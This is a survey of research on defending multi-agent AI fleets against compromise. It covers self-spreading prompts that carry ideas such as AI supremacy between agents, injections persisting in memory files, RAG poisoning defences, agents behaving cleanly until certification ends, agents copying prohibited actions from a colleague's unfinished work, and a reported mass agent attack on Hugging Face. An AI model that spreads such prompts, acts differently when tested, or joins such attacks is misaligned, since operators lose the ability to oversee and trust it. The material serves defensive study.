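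*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and then persuade others to adopt. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over people. An automated search repeatedly reworded them and kept the versions that spread best.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One started with the idea of AI supremacy in its system prompt and could only send messages. The idea spread to agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not to those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The contact pattern again mattered a lot, since the idea rarely spread past the second agent when the first could reach only one other.

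The second experiment paired infected agents with clean ones in chains of up to ten steps, erasing each agent's conversation between meetings so that an idea could survive only in the agent's files. Some ideas kept spreading but lost their original content. A message about the dominance of the United States became one about the Linux operating system. The search countered this drift by finding messages that included instructions to copy them word for word.

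Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an idea that spreads with probability p per meeting needs more than 1/p meetings per infected agent to keep growing, which is equivalent to R > 1. In tests of ideas that included a specific action, such as running a script, agents passed the idea on in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in a file that loads into the system prompt, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Such an idea therefore needs about two meetings per infected agent in the first case and six in the second.

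Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt made agents almost immune. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the idea, so recovery can spread too. Warnings worked less well against AgentWorm. The strongest rules the researchers found in public templates lowered its success rate only from 65% to 37%, which still gives β = 1.85 at five contacts per cycle. The difference may come from how the attacks enter. In AgentWorm, the malicious instructions could end up in the same trusted file as the warning, and the model often treated the two as equally authoritative.

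More capable models were often harder to infect, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action-based ideas even when the researchers put them in its identity file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An immune model also protects its neighbours, because contacts with it don't spread the infection. If R is 1.6 when all 13 reviewers are susceptible, replacing five with immune ones lowers it to 1.6 × 8/13 ≈ 0.98. But the eight susceptible reviewers could still form a quorum of seven if the outbreak infected at least seven of them.

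The same search failed to produce an idea that spread through a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

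### Spread without an attacker

In a September 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues use the epidemic model to explain how harmful behaviour might spread when nobody has planted it. One agent might break a rule by accident, and others might then copy it. Even if such accidents are rare, at least one becomes likely once a fleet has made enough decisions.

To test whether other agents would follow, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. They gave each agent an ordinary task, a direct request to take that action, or a record of unfinished work in which another model was about to take it. In the last case, the only new instruction was to continue. Across four model configurations, agents caused harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks and 40% to 95% of cases with unfinished work. The rates for unfinished work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than those for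 direct requests.

The result suggests that an agent's good behaviour on ordinary work is weak evidence of how it will respond to a compromised colleague. But each rate rests on only 20 runs, so even 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also presented the unfinished work as the agent's own history, which is probably more persuasive than a message from someone else. They didn't test whether affected agents would pass the behaviour on, so they didn't measure R or demonstrate a cascade.

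The researchers did show that supposedly separate agents may be connected in ways their operator doesn't realise. In one widely used tool for testing coding agents, the default settings put the agents' containers on a shared network, and the researchers could send data from one container to another. Turning off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood cited by Wu and colleagues. They were among some 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board. No outside attacker had compromised the agents, so the incident is evidence of correlated behaviour rather than infection in the sense used here. However, Wu and colleagues think the strategy may have passed from one agent to another.

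## Can isolation and restarts keep the number of compromised instances low?

An operator can limit how many instances read any one document so that a planted instruction reaches few of them. The operator can also restart instances regularly so that a compromise doesn't last. Both measures have guarantees, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for fleets of language models.

### One document per reader

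In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a question and puts them all into a model's context. A single malicious passage can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, which runs the model separately on each passage and then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the runs vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages, one of which the attacker inserted in place of the lowest-ranked sound passage. If the leading answer from the nine sound passages is at least two votes ahead of the runner-up, the malicious passage can't change the result, whatever it contains. In general, the lead must be larger than the number of malicious passages. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly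 under every possible attack of a given size, even one by someone who knows the defence.

Sound free-text answers may differ in wording, so one version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without access to the passages.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, with ten passages. The certified figures allow for one malicious passage.

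| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, short answer | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Search-engine questions, short answer | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Short biographies, score out of 100 | 72 | 62 | 46 |

The defence lowers accuracy only slightly on questions but by ten points on biographies, where keywords lose much of the content. Its accuracy under real attacks is higher than the certified figure. A prompt injection in one passage cut accuracy on short-answer news questions to 1% for ordinary RAG, while RobustRAG stayed at 64%. The certified figure is lower because it counts only questions for which the proof rules out a successful attack. It falls further as the number of malicious passages rises, and reaches zero at five out of ten.

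The company in the database example could give each of its 13 reviewers a different document about a proposed change. An attacker would then need seven malicious documents to capture the quorum, instead of one that all 13 read. But some documents will contain nothing useful, and their readers will have to abstain. Abstentions are unusable votes in He and Yu's sense, so with a trusted counter N must be greater than 2f + u. Six abstentions would lower the tolerance from six malicious documents to three, and the company would have to lower the quorum to four.

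The certificate is also stated in terms of the number of malicious documents, regardless of how many attackers wrote them. Xiang and colleagues expect few malicious passages because it is hard to push many web pages to the top of a search engine's results. A company's own document store may lack this obstacle, since one compromised instance with write access could add seven documents by itself.

### Keeping only the documents that agree

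Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, try to keep more of the content. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. Finally, the model reads that whole set together and writes the answer. The researchers tested it on GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained a prompt injection:

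| Task | Method | No attack | Top-ranked document malicious | Lowest-ranked document malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | Ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| News questions | RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| News questions | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | Ordinary RAG | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

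ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy, but its guarantee is weaker. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the chance that one of them gets into the final set shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. The theorem gives no figure for a set of ten. It also requires the contradiction checker's false-alarm rate between sound documents to be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of sound documents. That is about 6% for eight sound documents and 3% for 16, so the requirement becomes stricter as the fleet reads more documents. The checker in the study classifies about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately hard ones, so it is unclear whether it meets this requirement.

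The proof also assumes that a malicious document produces an answer that contradicts the sound answers. But an injection could stay inactive when the model reads its document alone and take effect only when the model reads it with others. It would then pass the check and reach the final step, where nothing isolates it. The adaptive attacks on MELON, which worked only in the run that contained the user's request, suggest that such injections are feasible.

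Shen and colleagues also report decent accuracy when up to 40% of 50 documents are malicious, using a version that repeatedly samples two documents at a time. But the malicious documents had the lowest ranks, which this version rarely samples. With the study's default weights, the bottom 20 documents make up under 4% of the draws. The result supports ranking documents by reliability, but it doesn't show that the system can tolerate 40% malicious documents if an attacker can get some into the top ranks.

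*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the model on every document. It converts eight documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and considers every group of three. It looks for a group that lies close to more than half of the groups, then gives the model a weighted average of that group's embeddings. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also looks for a geometric consensus, using a geometric median to estimate the direction of the sound majority.

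Tan and colleagues' guarantee requires more than half of the groups to contain no malicious document. With one malicious document out of eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. The guarantee therefore holds with one malicious document out of eight, or two out of 13. It limits how far the attacker can move the embedding but does not ensure a correct answer. They designed the method against false information rather than prompt injection. The method's main advantage is speed. It took about six seconds per question in their tests, compared with about 26 for RobustRAG.

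### Work that cannot be divided

Dividing the supporting documents does not protect against an injection in the proposed change, which all 13 reviewers must read. A program could remove comments from the change and pass on only the database commands, leaving the attacker less room to write instructions.

Other tasks require facts from several documents. One document may show that a contractor belongs to a certain group, and another that the change gives that group access to salaries. A reader who sees only one of them has no reason to object. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest breaking them into simpler ones. The operator can also give each reader several documents, but this leaves fewer readers. With 13 documents in groups of three, there are five readers, so three malicious documents in different groups are enough for a majority.

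The measured effect on accuracy varies by model. Tan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of questions written to need more than one source. Without an attack, it scored 57% on Mistral-7B, compared with 55% for ordinary RAG, but on Vicuna-7B it scored 44%, compared with 55%. One passage, or what Mistral learned during training, may often have been enough to answer the question. Tan and colleagues' own method scored 49% on Mistral without an attack and only 37% with poisoned documents, so it did not always find the right answer even when it resisted the attacker's.

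### An attacker who moves between instances

Even if attackers compromise only a few instances at a time, a fleet that runs for months may eventually have more than f compromised members. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes a *mobile attacker*, who moves through a network like a virus. The attacker can control up to a fixed fraction of the machines in any round, and over many rounds may infect all of them. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that the defenders can detect infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones.

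That is hard for an operator of language models, because a compromised reviewer may vote normally until the attacker needs it. *Proactive recovery* avoids the need for detection by restoring every replica to a clean state on a schedule. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* describes an algorithm that uses this method to survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a short "window of vulnerability". The tolerance f then applies to each window instead of the whole life of the fleet. An instance compromised just after its restart stays compromised until the next one, so the window is at least as long as a full cycle of restarts.

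### What a restart costs in tolerance

Instances can't vote while they restart. In 2010, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, designed a recovery service that always keeps enough replicas running. A restarting instance casts no usable vote, so the number restarting at once, k, takes the place of u in the earlier condition N > 3f + 2u. The requirement is therefore

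N ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

With 13 instances and one restart at a time, f falls from four to three, and the quorum stays at nine. Restarting two at once lowers f to two. The company would need 15 instances to restart one at a time and still tolerate four compromised ones. With a trusted counter, the requirement is only N ≥ 2f + k + 1, so restarting one at a time lowers f from six to five. An attacker would still need seven instances to pass a bad change, but six could now block a good one during a restart.

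The formula assumes that a sound instance never votes twice on the same proposal. A restarted model has no memory of its earlier vote, so the software around it has to keep a record of that vote. The restart must also make whatever the attacker stole useless. If the instance keeps its old signing key, an attacker who copied the key can still vote in its name.

Restarts must also happen on time, even when the attacker controls the instance and delays messages, so the program that triggers them has to run outside the fleet. Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006) examined this problem for networks without reliable timing. The guarantee depends on an assumed maximum rate of faults. An attacker who exceeds that rate, or slows the restarts, can compromise more than f instances at once.

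Sousa, Bessani and colleagues also let sound replicas restart others that they suspect are compromised. This could speed up recovery, but compromised reviewers might use it to keep sound reviewers offline. If at most three instances are compromised, requiring four reviewers to agree before an early restart ensures that at least one of the four is sound.

### How often to restart

Suppose an attacker compromises one more instance every eight hours on average, at random times and independently of earlier successes. Without restarts, the 13 reviewers could tolerate four, and the fifth would fall after 40 hours on average. With restarts, the question is how often more than three fall within one window. If the window lasts T hours, the average number is m = T/8, and the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent random events in a fixed time, gives

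P(more than 3) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

| Window | Average number compromised | More than three in one window | In at least one window over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3 | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 12 hours | 1.5 | 6.6% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 0.75 | 0.7% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 0.125 | 0.0009% | 0.7% |

Shortening the window from 24 hours to six cuts the risk per window by a factor of about 50. But a month contains 120 six-hour windows, and the fleet is still more likely than not to fail in at least one of them. The last column counts only back-to-back windows, so it misses bursts that straddle two windows. Including those could raise the figure for one-hour windows to almost 3%.

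To complete a cycle in six hours, the company would restart one reviewer every 28 minutes. A one-hour cycle would require a restart about every five minutes. That would be difficult for servers that have to restore a large database, but a reviewer that needs only an empty context and a fixed prompt can restart quickly.

### The same injection works again

The calculation assumes that each compromise takes the attacker eight hours. That may be reasonable for stolen sessions, but an attacker can reuse an injection in a shared document with no extra work. A restarted reviewer has the same weights and prompt, so it is just as vulnerable as before. Restarting it on a different model helps only if the injection doesn't work on that model.

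Suppose a malicious document stays in the store, and a clean reviewer reads it and falls after h hours on average. If every reviewer restarts once every T hours, at staggered times, the average share of the fleet that is compromised is

1 − (h/T) × (1 − e^(−T/h)).

For h = 2, restarting every six hours leaves an average of 8.9 of the 13 reviewers compromised. Hourly restarts lower the average to 2.8, just under the limit of three, and restarts every 15 minutes lower it to 0.8. Frequent restarts can therefore contain the attack, but removing the document would end it. If the injection is in the proposal, restarts don't help, because every reviewer reads it just before voting.

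### Memory brings the attack back

A restart may also reload the attack, as happened with AgentWorm's startup file. Zha and Wang looked for similar weak points in three open-source agent programs and found 31 files or stores that an agent could write to and that later fed into its context. 26 of these fed into the user's prompt, where models followed malicious instructions more readily than in the system prompt. Some belonged to scheduled tasks, so the agent reloaded the instructions without receiving a message.

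Restricting permissions helped only partly. In one of the three programs, an agent that couldn't send messages still became permanently infected, and one that couldn't write files still passed the attack on. Preventing both permanent infection and spread required removing both permissions, which would also stop the agent from doing much of its normal work.

Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That figure measures how often the entries got into memory, not the harm they later cause. He also found that no benchmark in his survey tests threats that carry over between sessions, so an operator has no standard way to check whether a restart has cleaned an agent.

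Restoring the memory from a backup is safe only if the backup predates the attack, which is hard to know when an instruction can lie dormant for weeks. A reviewer that keeps no memory avoids this problem, but it also loses legitimate lessons from earlier reviews. In the epidemic model, restarts that reload the attack don't increase the recovery rate, however often they happen.

### Blocking the way back in

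Zha and Wang's proposed defence, RTW-A, aims to interrupt a sequence of three events. A compromised agent writes the attacker's text to a file, an agent later reads the file into its context, and that agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command. The defence has four parts, all of which ordinary software enforces outside the model:

- It labels files that contain outside text or that an agent wrote after reading such text. An agent with risky permissions can't load a labelled file into its context, although a simple program may still check the file and report, for example, whether its format is valid.
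- It prevents agents from changing the files that define their identity and rules. Only an administrator can update them, through a separate channel.
- It holds new memories in a waiting area. A memory becomes permanent only if it fits a fixed format and comes from an allowed source, with limits on its scope, authority and lifetime. Free-form instructions fail this check, and the model cannot approve its own entries.
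- It withdraws risky permissions from an agent that has read untrusted text. The agent can still summarise or classify the text.

Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's text can complete the sequence. If the text comes from a labelled file, the software blocks the read. If it comes directly from outside, the software allows the read but blocks the risky action. The proof requires that the software controls every such read and action, that labels stay with the files across restarts, that the starting state is trusted, and that the model cannot remove labels. The first condition fails if an agent can reach the file system by another route.

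The proof is sound largely because the rules treat everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as dangerous, whether or not that text influenced what the agent wrote. There is little evidence on how much useful work remains possible under such strict rules. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three programs and report that it blocked all of their attacks without disrupting legitimate work. However, they give no figures for delays or wrongly blocked tasks, and they did not adapt the attacks to the defence.

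Every database reviewer reads a proposal from someone who may be an attacker, so under RTW-A every reviewer loses its risky permissions before it votes. If approving a change counts as a risky action, the fleet can't approve anything without a person. If it doesn't, the defence keeps an injection from persisting after the vote or spreading to other instances, but seven reviewers that have just read the injection can still approve the change.

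## How large should the safety margin be?

A fleet's *safety margin* is its tolerance minus the largest number of compromised instances the designer expects in a credible attack. If the 13 database reviewers can tolerate four and a credible attacker could take over two, the margin is two. No single rule, such as "safe while fewer than 20% of the instances are compromised", works for every fleet, even among fleets that decide by simple majority vote.

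### Why no single percentage is safe

Lago and colleagues show how the safe share depends on the question. Suppose an attacker compromises a share α of a very large fleet at random, and all the compromised instances vote for the wrong answer. Let s be the share of sound instances that vote for the right one. Right votes then make up (1 − α)s of the total. They must exceed one half, so

s > 1/2 + α/(2(1 − α)).

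For α = 20%, s must exceed 62.5%.

An attacker who knows how each instance would vote can do more damage with the same number of takeovers, because random takeovers include some instances that would have been wrong anyway. If the attacker takes over only instances that would vote for the right answer, the share voting for it falls by the full α. That share must therefore start above 1/2 + α, or 70% when α is 20%, for the right answer to keep its majority.

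A fleet with 20% of its instances compromised can therefore decide easy questions correctly but fail on hard ones. If 95% of sound instances reject an obviously bad change, the fleet can withstand random compromise of up to 47% of its members. If only 55% reject a subtly bad one, the limit is 9%.

These limits assume that the whole fleet votes. A panel is only a sample, so it can reach the wrong answer by chance even when the fleet would be right. To account for this, the paper adds an allowance that shrinks as the panel grows. The table includes this allowance and shows how much support the right answer needs for a majority vote to go wrong at most 1% of the time.

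| Panel size | No attacker | 20% compromised at random | 20% compromised, all supporters of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| 101 | 61% | 77% | 81% |
| 1,537 | 53% | 66% | 73% |
| No limit | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |

A panel of 13 drawn from a fleet that is 20% compromised needs nearly all of its sound instances to be right. Larger panels can tolerate more disagreement, but they help only when the share of sound instances that are right is above the figure in the bottom row. Suppose 60% of sound instances are right and 20% of the fleet is compromised at random. Right votes then make up 48% of the total, so a panel of 13 decides wrongly 56% of the time and a panel of 1,537 decides wrongly 94% of the time.

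These figures, like the paper's other guarantees, don't cover an attacker who acts after seeing the panel, because such an attacker could take over a majority of it.

Lago and colleagues recommend a curve rather than one percentage. For each α, it shows what share of the operator's tasks has enough support. This is more honest, but an attacker will pick from the tasks that lack enough support. The researchers work at GenLayer Labs, whose own system uses voting panels. They warn that their curves do not guarantee the security of a deployed network.

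### From a requirement to a number of instances

A designer can combine these results with the earlier ones in five steps.

1. State the failure criterion for each harm separately.
2. Set a target probability for each harm, and say how many attempts it covers.
3. Add up the chances of every single cause that could compromise a quorum at once. If the total exceeds the target, deal with those causes before choosing N.
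4. Decide how many instances the strongest credible attacker could take over by other means, add a margin, and call the result f. Measure e and u, the limits on mistaken approvals and unusable votes.
5. Choose N and q. With a trusted counter, q must be at least f + e + 1 and at most N − f − u, so N must be at least 2f + e + u + 1. Without one, q must also exceed (N + f)/2.

For the database, the main harm is a bad change, which falls under the quorum criterion. The password falls under the any-one criterion, so the company takes it away from all the reviewers. It then accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single attempt gets a bad change through. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts a year would have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company also needs to limit attempts or accept less risk per attempt.

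Step 3 causes trouble with the earlier illustrative figures. If each reviewer has a 2% risk and a tenth of that is shared, the shared part alone is 0.2%, twice the target. Running 101 reviewers instead of 13 wouldn't lower it. The company could require two administrators to sign off any edit to the system prompt, and strip comments out of proposals before the reviewers read them. If such measures halve the risk per reviewer to 1% and the shared fraction to a twentieth, the shared part falls to 0.05%. Counting only compromises, a majority of three reviewers then fails 0.077% of the time and a majority of five 0.051%. Adding copies can't bring the failure rate below 0.05%, so copies beyond about five barely reduce the risk from compromises.

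The company needs more than five because reviewers also make mistakes, and an attacker may take over several of them separately. Suppose a credible attacker could steal the sessions of two reviewers, and tests support e = 2 and u = 1. With a margin of two, f is four and N must be at least 8 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the existing 13 are enough.

The designer should count every reviewer a credible attacker could compromise before the operator responds. If one compromised reviewer can message five others, the count should include any the attack might reach through those messages. If the company restarts reviewers on a schedule, the count covers the time between two restarts.

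The choice of q divides the margin between two kinds of failure:

| Quorum | Compromised reviewers tolerated before a bad change can pass | Compromised reviewers tolerated before they can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 |

A quorum of seven or eight gives the full tolerance of four. If a bad change would do far more harm than a delay, nine may be better because it leaves a margin of four against bad changes and one against blocking.

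Adding copies can also stop helping in step 5, because e and u tend to grow with the fleet. The earlier fleet of 13, with e = 5 and u = 3, can tolerate two compromised members. If the proportions of mistaken and unusable votes stay the same, 26 copies can tolerate only four. If the two proportions add up to one or more, no number of copies is enough. In He and Yu's example of seven hypothetical copies, e = 5 and u = 2, so the proportions add up to exactly one.

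### What testing can establish

The sizing example leaves a probability of about 0.05% for mistakes, meaning cases in which more than two sound reviewers approve the bad change. This is nearly all of what remains of the 0.1% target, because the chance that five or more reviewers are compromised separately is only about one in ten million. The company has to show that the probability of such mistakes is no higher than about 0.05%.

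If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 1 in 630. To support a rate of 0.05%, the company would need to test about 6,000 bad changes and find none with more than two mistaken approvals. Each trial involves all 13 reviewers, so this would take about 78,000 model calls. If the company tested only 500 changes and saw no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, 12 times what the design allows.

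The trials must also be independent. If a tester reaches 6,000 trials by running 60 injections 100 times each, and each injection either always works or never does, the repetitions add no information. The 60 clean results then put an upper bound of only about 5% on the rate.

Even a perfect sample of attacks supports conclusions only about the set of attacks it was drawn from. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their developers' own tests.

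### An attacker who waits for the test to end

An attacker may behave exactly like a clean system during the test and start the attack only after the tester issues a certificate. No test can distinguish the compromised system from a clean one before then, because everything the tester sees has the same probabilities in both cases. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm this strategy allows.

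Suppose the certificate allows H further tasks without inspection, and a clean system passes the test with probability at least 1 − γ. If the rate of harmful events is p without an attack and v with one, the attacker can cause an average of at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

extra harmful events. Take 3,000 database changes, a clean system that passes 95% of the time, and an attack that raises the rate of harmful approvals from 0.1% to 5%. The result is about 140 extra harmful approvals. A longer or stricter test doesn't lower that figure if clean systems still pass as often, because the formula doesn't contain the length of the test.

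Singh tried this on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. All 48 test runs received a certificate. Each run was then continued twice for four tasks, once with injections and once without. Security violations occurred in 96 of the 192 tasks with injections and in none of the 191 clean tasks that had a valid result.

The attacker doesn't need to see the certificate. In another experiment, a language model chose when to attack, and its only information before each task was a hint with 80% accuracy. On average, it estimated the probability that testing had ended at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 for a model that received random hints. This difference is less certain than the others because it was no longer statistically clear when Singh counted undefined results in the least favourable way.

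The theorem assumes that the attacker keeps its access and that nobody can withdraw the certificate. A dormant instruction in a document store could meet the first assumption. An outsider whose first proposal comes after the test has the same advantage without having to hide.

Withdrawing the certificate limits the damage. Singh describes a monitor that compares the record of harmful events with a reference rate and permanently stops the system when the evidence of an excess is strong enough. The excess it allows grows roughly with the square root of H, the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks about doubles the excess. In 48 attacked runs of up to 24 tasks, the monitor cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per run, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current reading. It stopped 45 of these runs and none of the 48 clean ones.

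Much of that gain came from the monitored runs doing less work. They completed 12.2 tasks on average, so the violation rate per task fell only from 50% to 31%. The monitor also has to observe harmful events before it can react to them. That may be acceptable for small errors the company can reverse, but reacting afterward is too late if the error is deleting a database.

### Test results that expire

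He and Yu propose treating test results as a credential that expires. The operator measures e and u for a given committee and type of work, then uses the upper end of each confidence interval to choose the quorum. A signed record, which they call a risk profile, lists the committee, the quorum, the type of work, the measurements, the versions of every model and tool, and how much the reviewers' sources of evidence may overlap. Before each vote, software checks that the proposal and the reviewers still match the record.

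The record typically expires after 30 days, or immediately if a model, tool or document source changes. The operator also revokes it if response times or capabilities fall outside agreed limits, or if an audit finds that a bad change got through. Renewal requires new test cases.

Until retesting is complete, the system either passes decisions to people or raises the quorum to N − f. For the 13 reviewers with f = 4, that means nine approvals.

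A commercial provider may change a model without announcing it. He and Yu therefore want operators to run a small set of standard cases continuously and to treat any change in behaviour as a reason to retest. They also suggest setting the limits more cautiously when the operator can't find out how a model was trained.

To renew the measurements every 30 days at the precision in the sizing example, the company would need 6,000 new bad changes with known answers each month. He and Yu suggest the 30-day setting but don't derive it from how quickly such measurements go out of date.

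Certificate expiry shortens the period a waiting attacker can exploit. At 100 changes a day, a 30-day certificate covers 3,000 changes and a weekly one covers 700. But an attacker who can recognise the retest can go dormant again while it runs. Hiding test cases among ordinary proposals throughout the month would make the retest harder to recognise.

### A guarantee that survives adaptive attackers

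Some narrower statistical guarantees do hold against attackers who adapt. Khosravi and Huo (2026) study public leaderboards in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. An attacker can watch the standings and add forged votes whenever a comparison is close.

The method states how many corrupted votes each claim can withstand, for example "model A leads model B unless an attacker corrupted more than 200 votes". The chance that the leaderboard ever publishes a false claim of this kind about a given pair of models is at most 5%, no matter how many votes the attacker corrupts or when.

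The calculation follows an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on A before every vote. With a bet size of 0.2, each win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 and each loss multiplies it by 0.9. If A is no better than B and all the votes are genuine, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

Suppose the gambler has $20 million, a million times the threshold. A forged win can multiply the money by at most 1.1, so an attacker would need 145 of them to multiply it by a million. The claim can therefore withstand 144 forged votes. An attacker who can turn a recorded loss into a win gains a factor of 1.1/0.9 from each vote, so the claim can withstand only 68 altered votes.

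Khosravi and Huo analyzed 1.8 million real votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and found that claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes. The claim about the closest of the four pairs they plotted could withstand about 200. They also simulated attacks that promoted a slightly worse model. When 400 forged votes arrived in a single burst, an ordinary confidence interval supported the false ranking every time, while their method did so about 1% of the time.

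The guarantee is compatible with Singh's result because it covers only the votes already collected, not how either model will behave in the future. It also includes a calculation of how much corruption would overturn the claim, instead of assuming a limit in advance.

The database company couldn't use this method on a single vote by 13 copies. The method assumes that if the claim is false, each genuine vote is no more likely to support it than to oppose it, whatever the earlier votes were. Copies of one model violate that assumption, because a bad change that has fooled the first few will probably fool the next.

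It would be better to use the method to compare two committees over many test cases and state how many corrupted results would reverse the conclusion. The method also shows that if the company tests 27 committees and deploys the one that looks best, the evidence for that committee has to be stronger than if it had chosen that committee in advance, by the equivalent of about 35 forged votes at a bet size of 0.2.

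### Margins in nuclear and industrial safety

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide how many failures a redundant system should survive. US regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Several failures that result from one occurrence count as a single failure. For example, the electric power criterion in What Is Nuclear's *10 CFR 50 App A* requires a plant's on-site supplies to have enough independence, redundancy and testability to perform their safety functions "assuming a single failure".

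A fleet designer can count the same way. In the mixed fleet, which has five reviewers on one model and four on each of two others, an injection that works on the first model counts as one occurrence but compromises five reviewers. To survive it, the fleet needs f = 5, which is possible with 13 instances and a trusted counter only if e and u add up to no more than two. An attack that also works on a second model compromises nine reviewers, far more than the fleet can tolerate.

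The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes several known gaps in the criterion in *Item C-13*. The concern began with identical components failing together under the same conditions. It later grew to include sensors shared between control and protection systems, and failures that trigger further failures. The counterparts in a fleet include copies of one model, a document store used by both the agents proposing changes and those reviewing them, and self-spreading prompts.

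For digital control systems, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires applicants to analyse each common-cause failure they can postulate and to assess the plant's diversity. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives reviewers guidance on failures from hidden design defects, which every copy of a program would share.

Industrial engineers often instead use the beta factor, the share of failures that they assume have a common cause. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, describes how to estimate it by scoring a design on points such as separation and diversity. The NRC uses reports of equipment failures to identify common-cause events and estimate how often they happen.

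Those estimates don't transfer well to deliberate attacks. Past failures help predict the next one only if similar causes keep operating at similar rates. An attacker looks for whichever cause affects the most reviewers, so a β of 10% measured on accidents could be close to 100% for an injection in the proposal. A hidden defect that one input in a billion would trigger by accident may be easy to trigger deliberately.

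The single-failure criterion has a similar weakness. It makes sense when a second, unrelated failure is unlikely before engineers repair the first. But an attacker who has compromised one reviewer may find a second easier to compromise, and can wait to strike until another is restarting. Listing the possible common causes is still useful, but the designer has to assume that an attacker will pick the worst one.

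### Extra copies or other safeguards?

Suppose the company has money for one improvement to the 13-reviewer fleet, which has a 0.1% chance of passing a bad change in an attack. Doubling the number of copies would at most halve that chance, because 0.05% comes from shared causes and would stay the same. The reduction might be much smaller, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

An independent check would reduce the risk more. If ordinary software catches nine out of ten of the bad changes that get past the reviewers, the risk falls to 0.01%. The software might reject any change that grants new access to salary records, or run the change on a copy of the database and compare the results with a set of rules. It has to examine the commands themselves, because a second language model that reads the same proposal may fall for the same injection. He and Yu also consider such external checks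 the strongest basis for testing a committee, because they supply reliably correct answers. However, many bad changes break no written rule, so these checks would miss them.

Using more varied models can reduce the number of reviewers that fail together, but He and Yu point out that it also raises costs, slows decisions and exposes sensitive data to more outside companies. A model that lacks the right tools or knowledge may mostly add unusable votes.

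Narrower permissions limit the harm when everything else fails. If the program that applies changes can edit individual records but cannot delete tables or grant access, even 13 compromised reviewers can't make it do either. This protection doesn't depend on any estimate of β or e, so it is more reliable than a larger f. But the company will sometimes need to delete a table, and somebody must then have permission to do it.

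Delay can make some actions reversible. He and Yu suggest carrying out a change in an isolated copy while the reviewers deliberate, and holding back outside effects such as emails and payments until the quorum approves. The company could extend the delay until a day after approval, to give a monitor or a person time to object.

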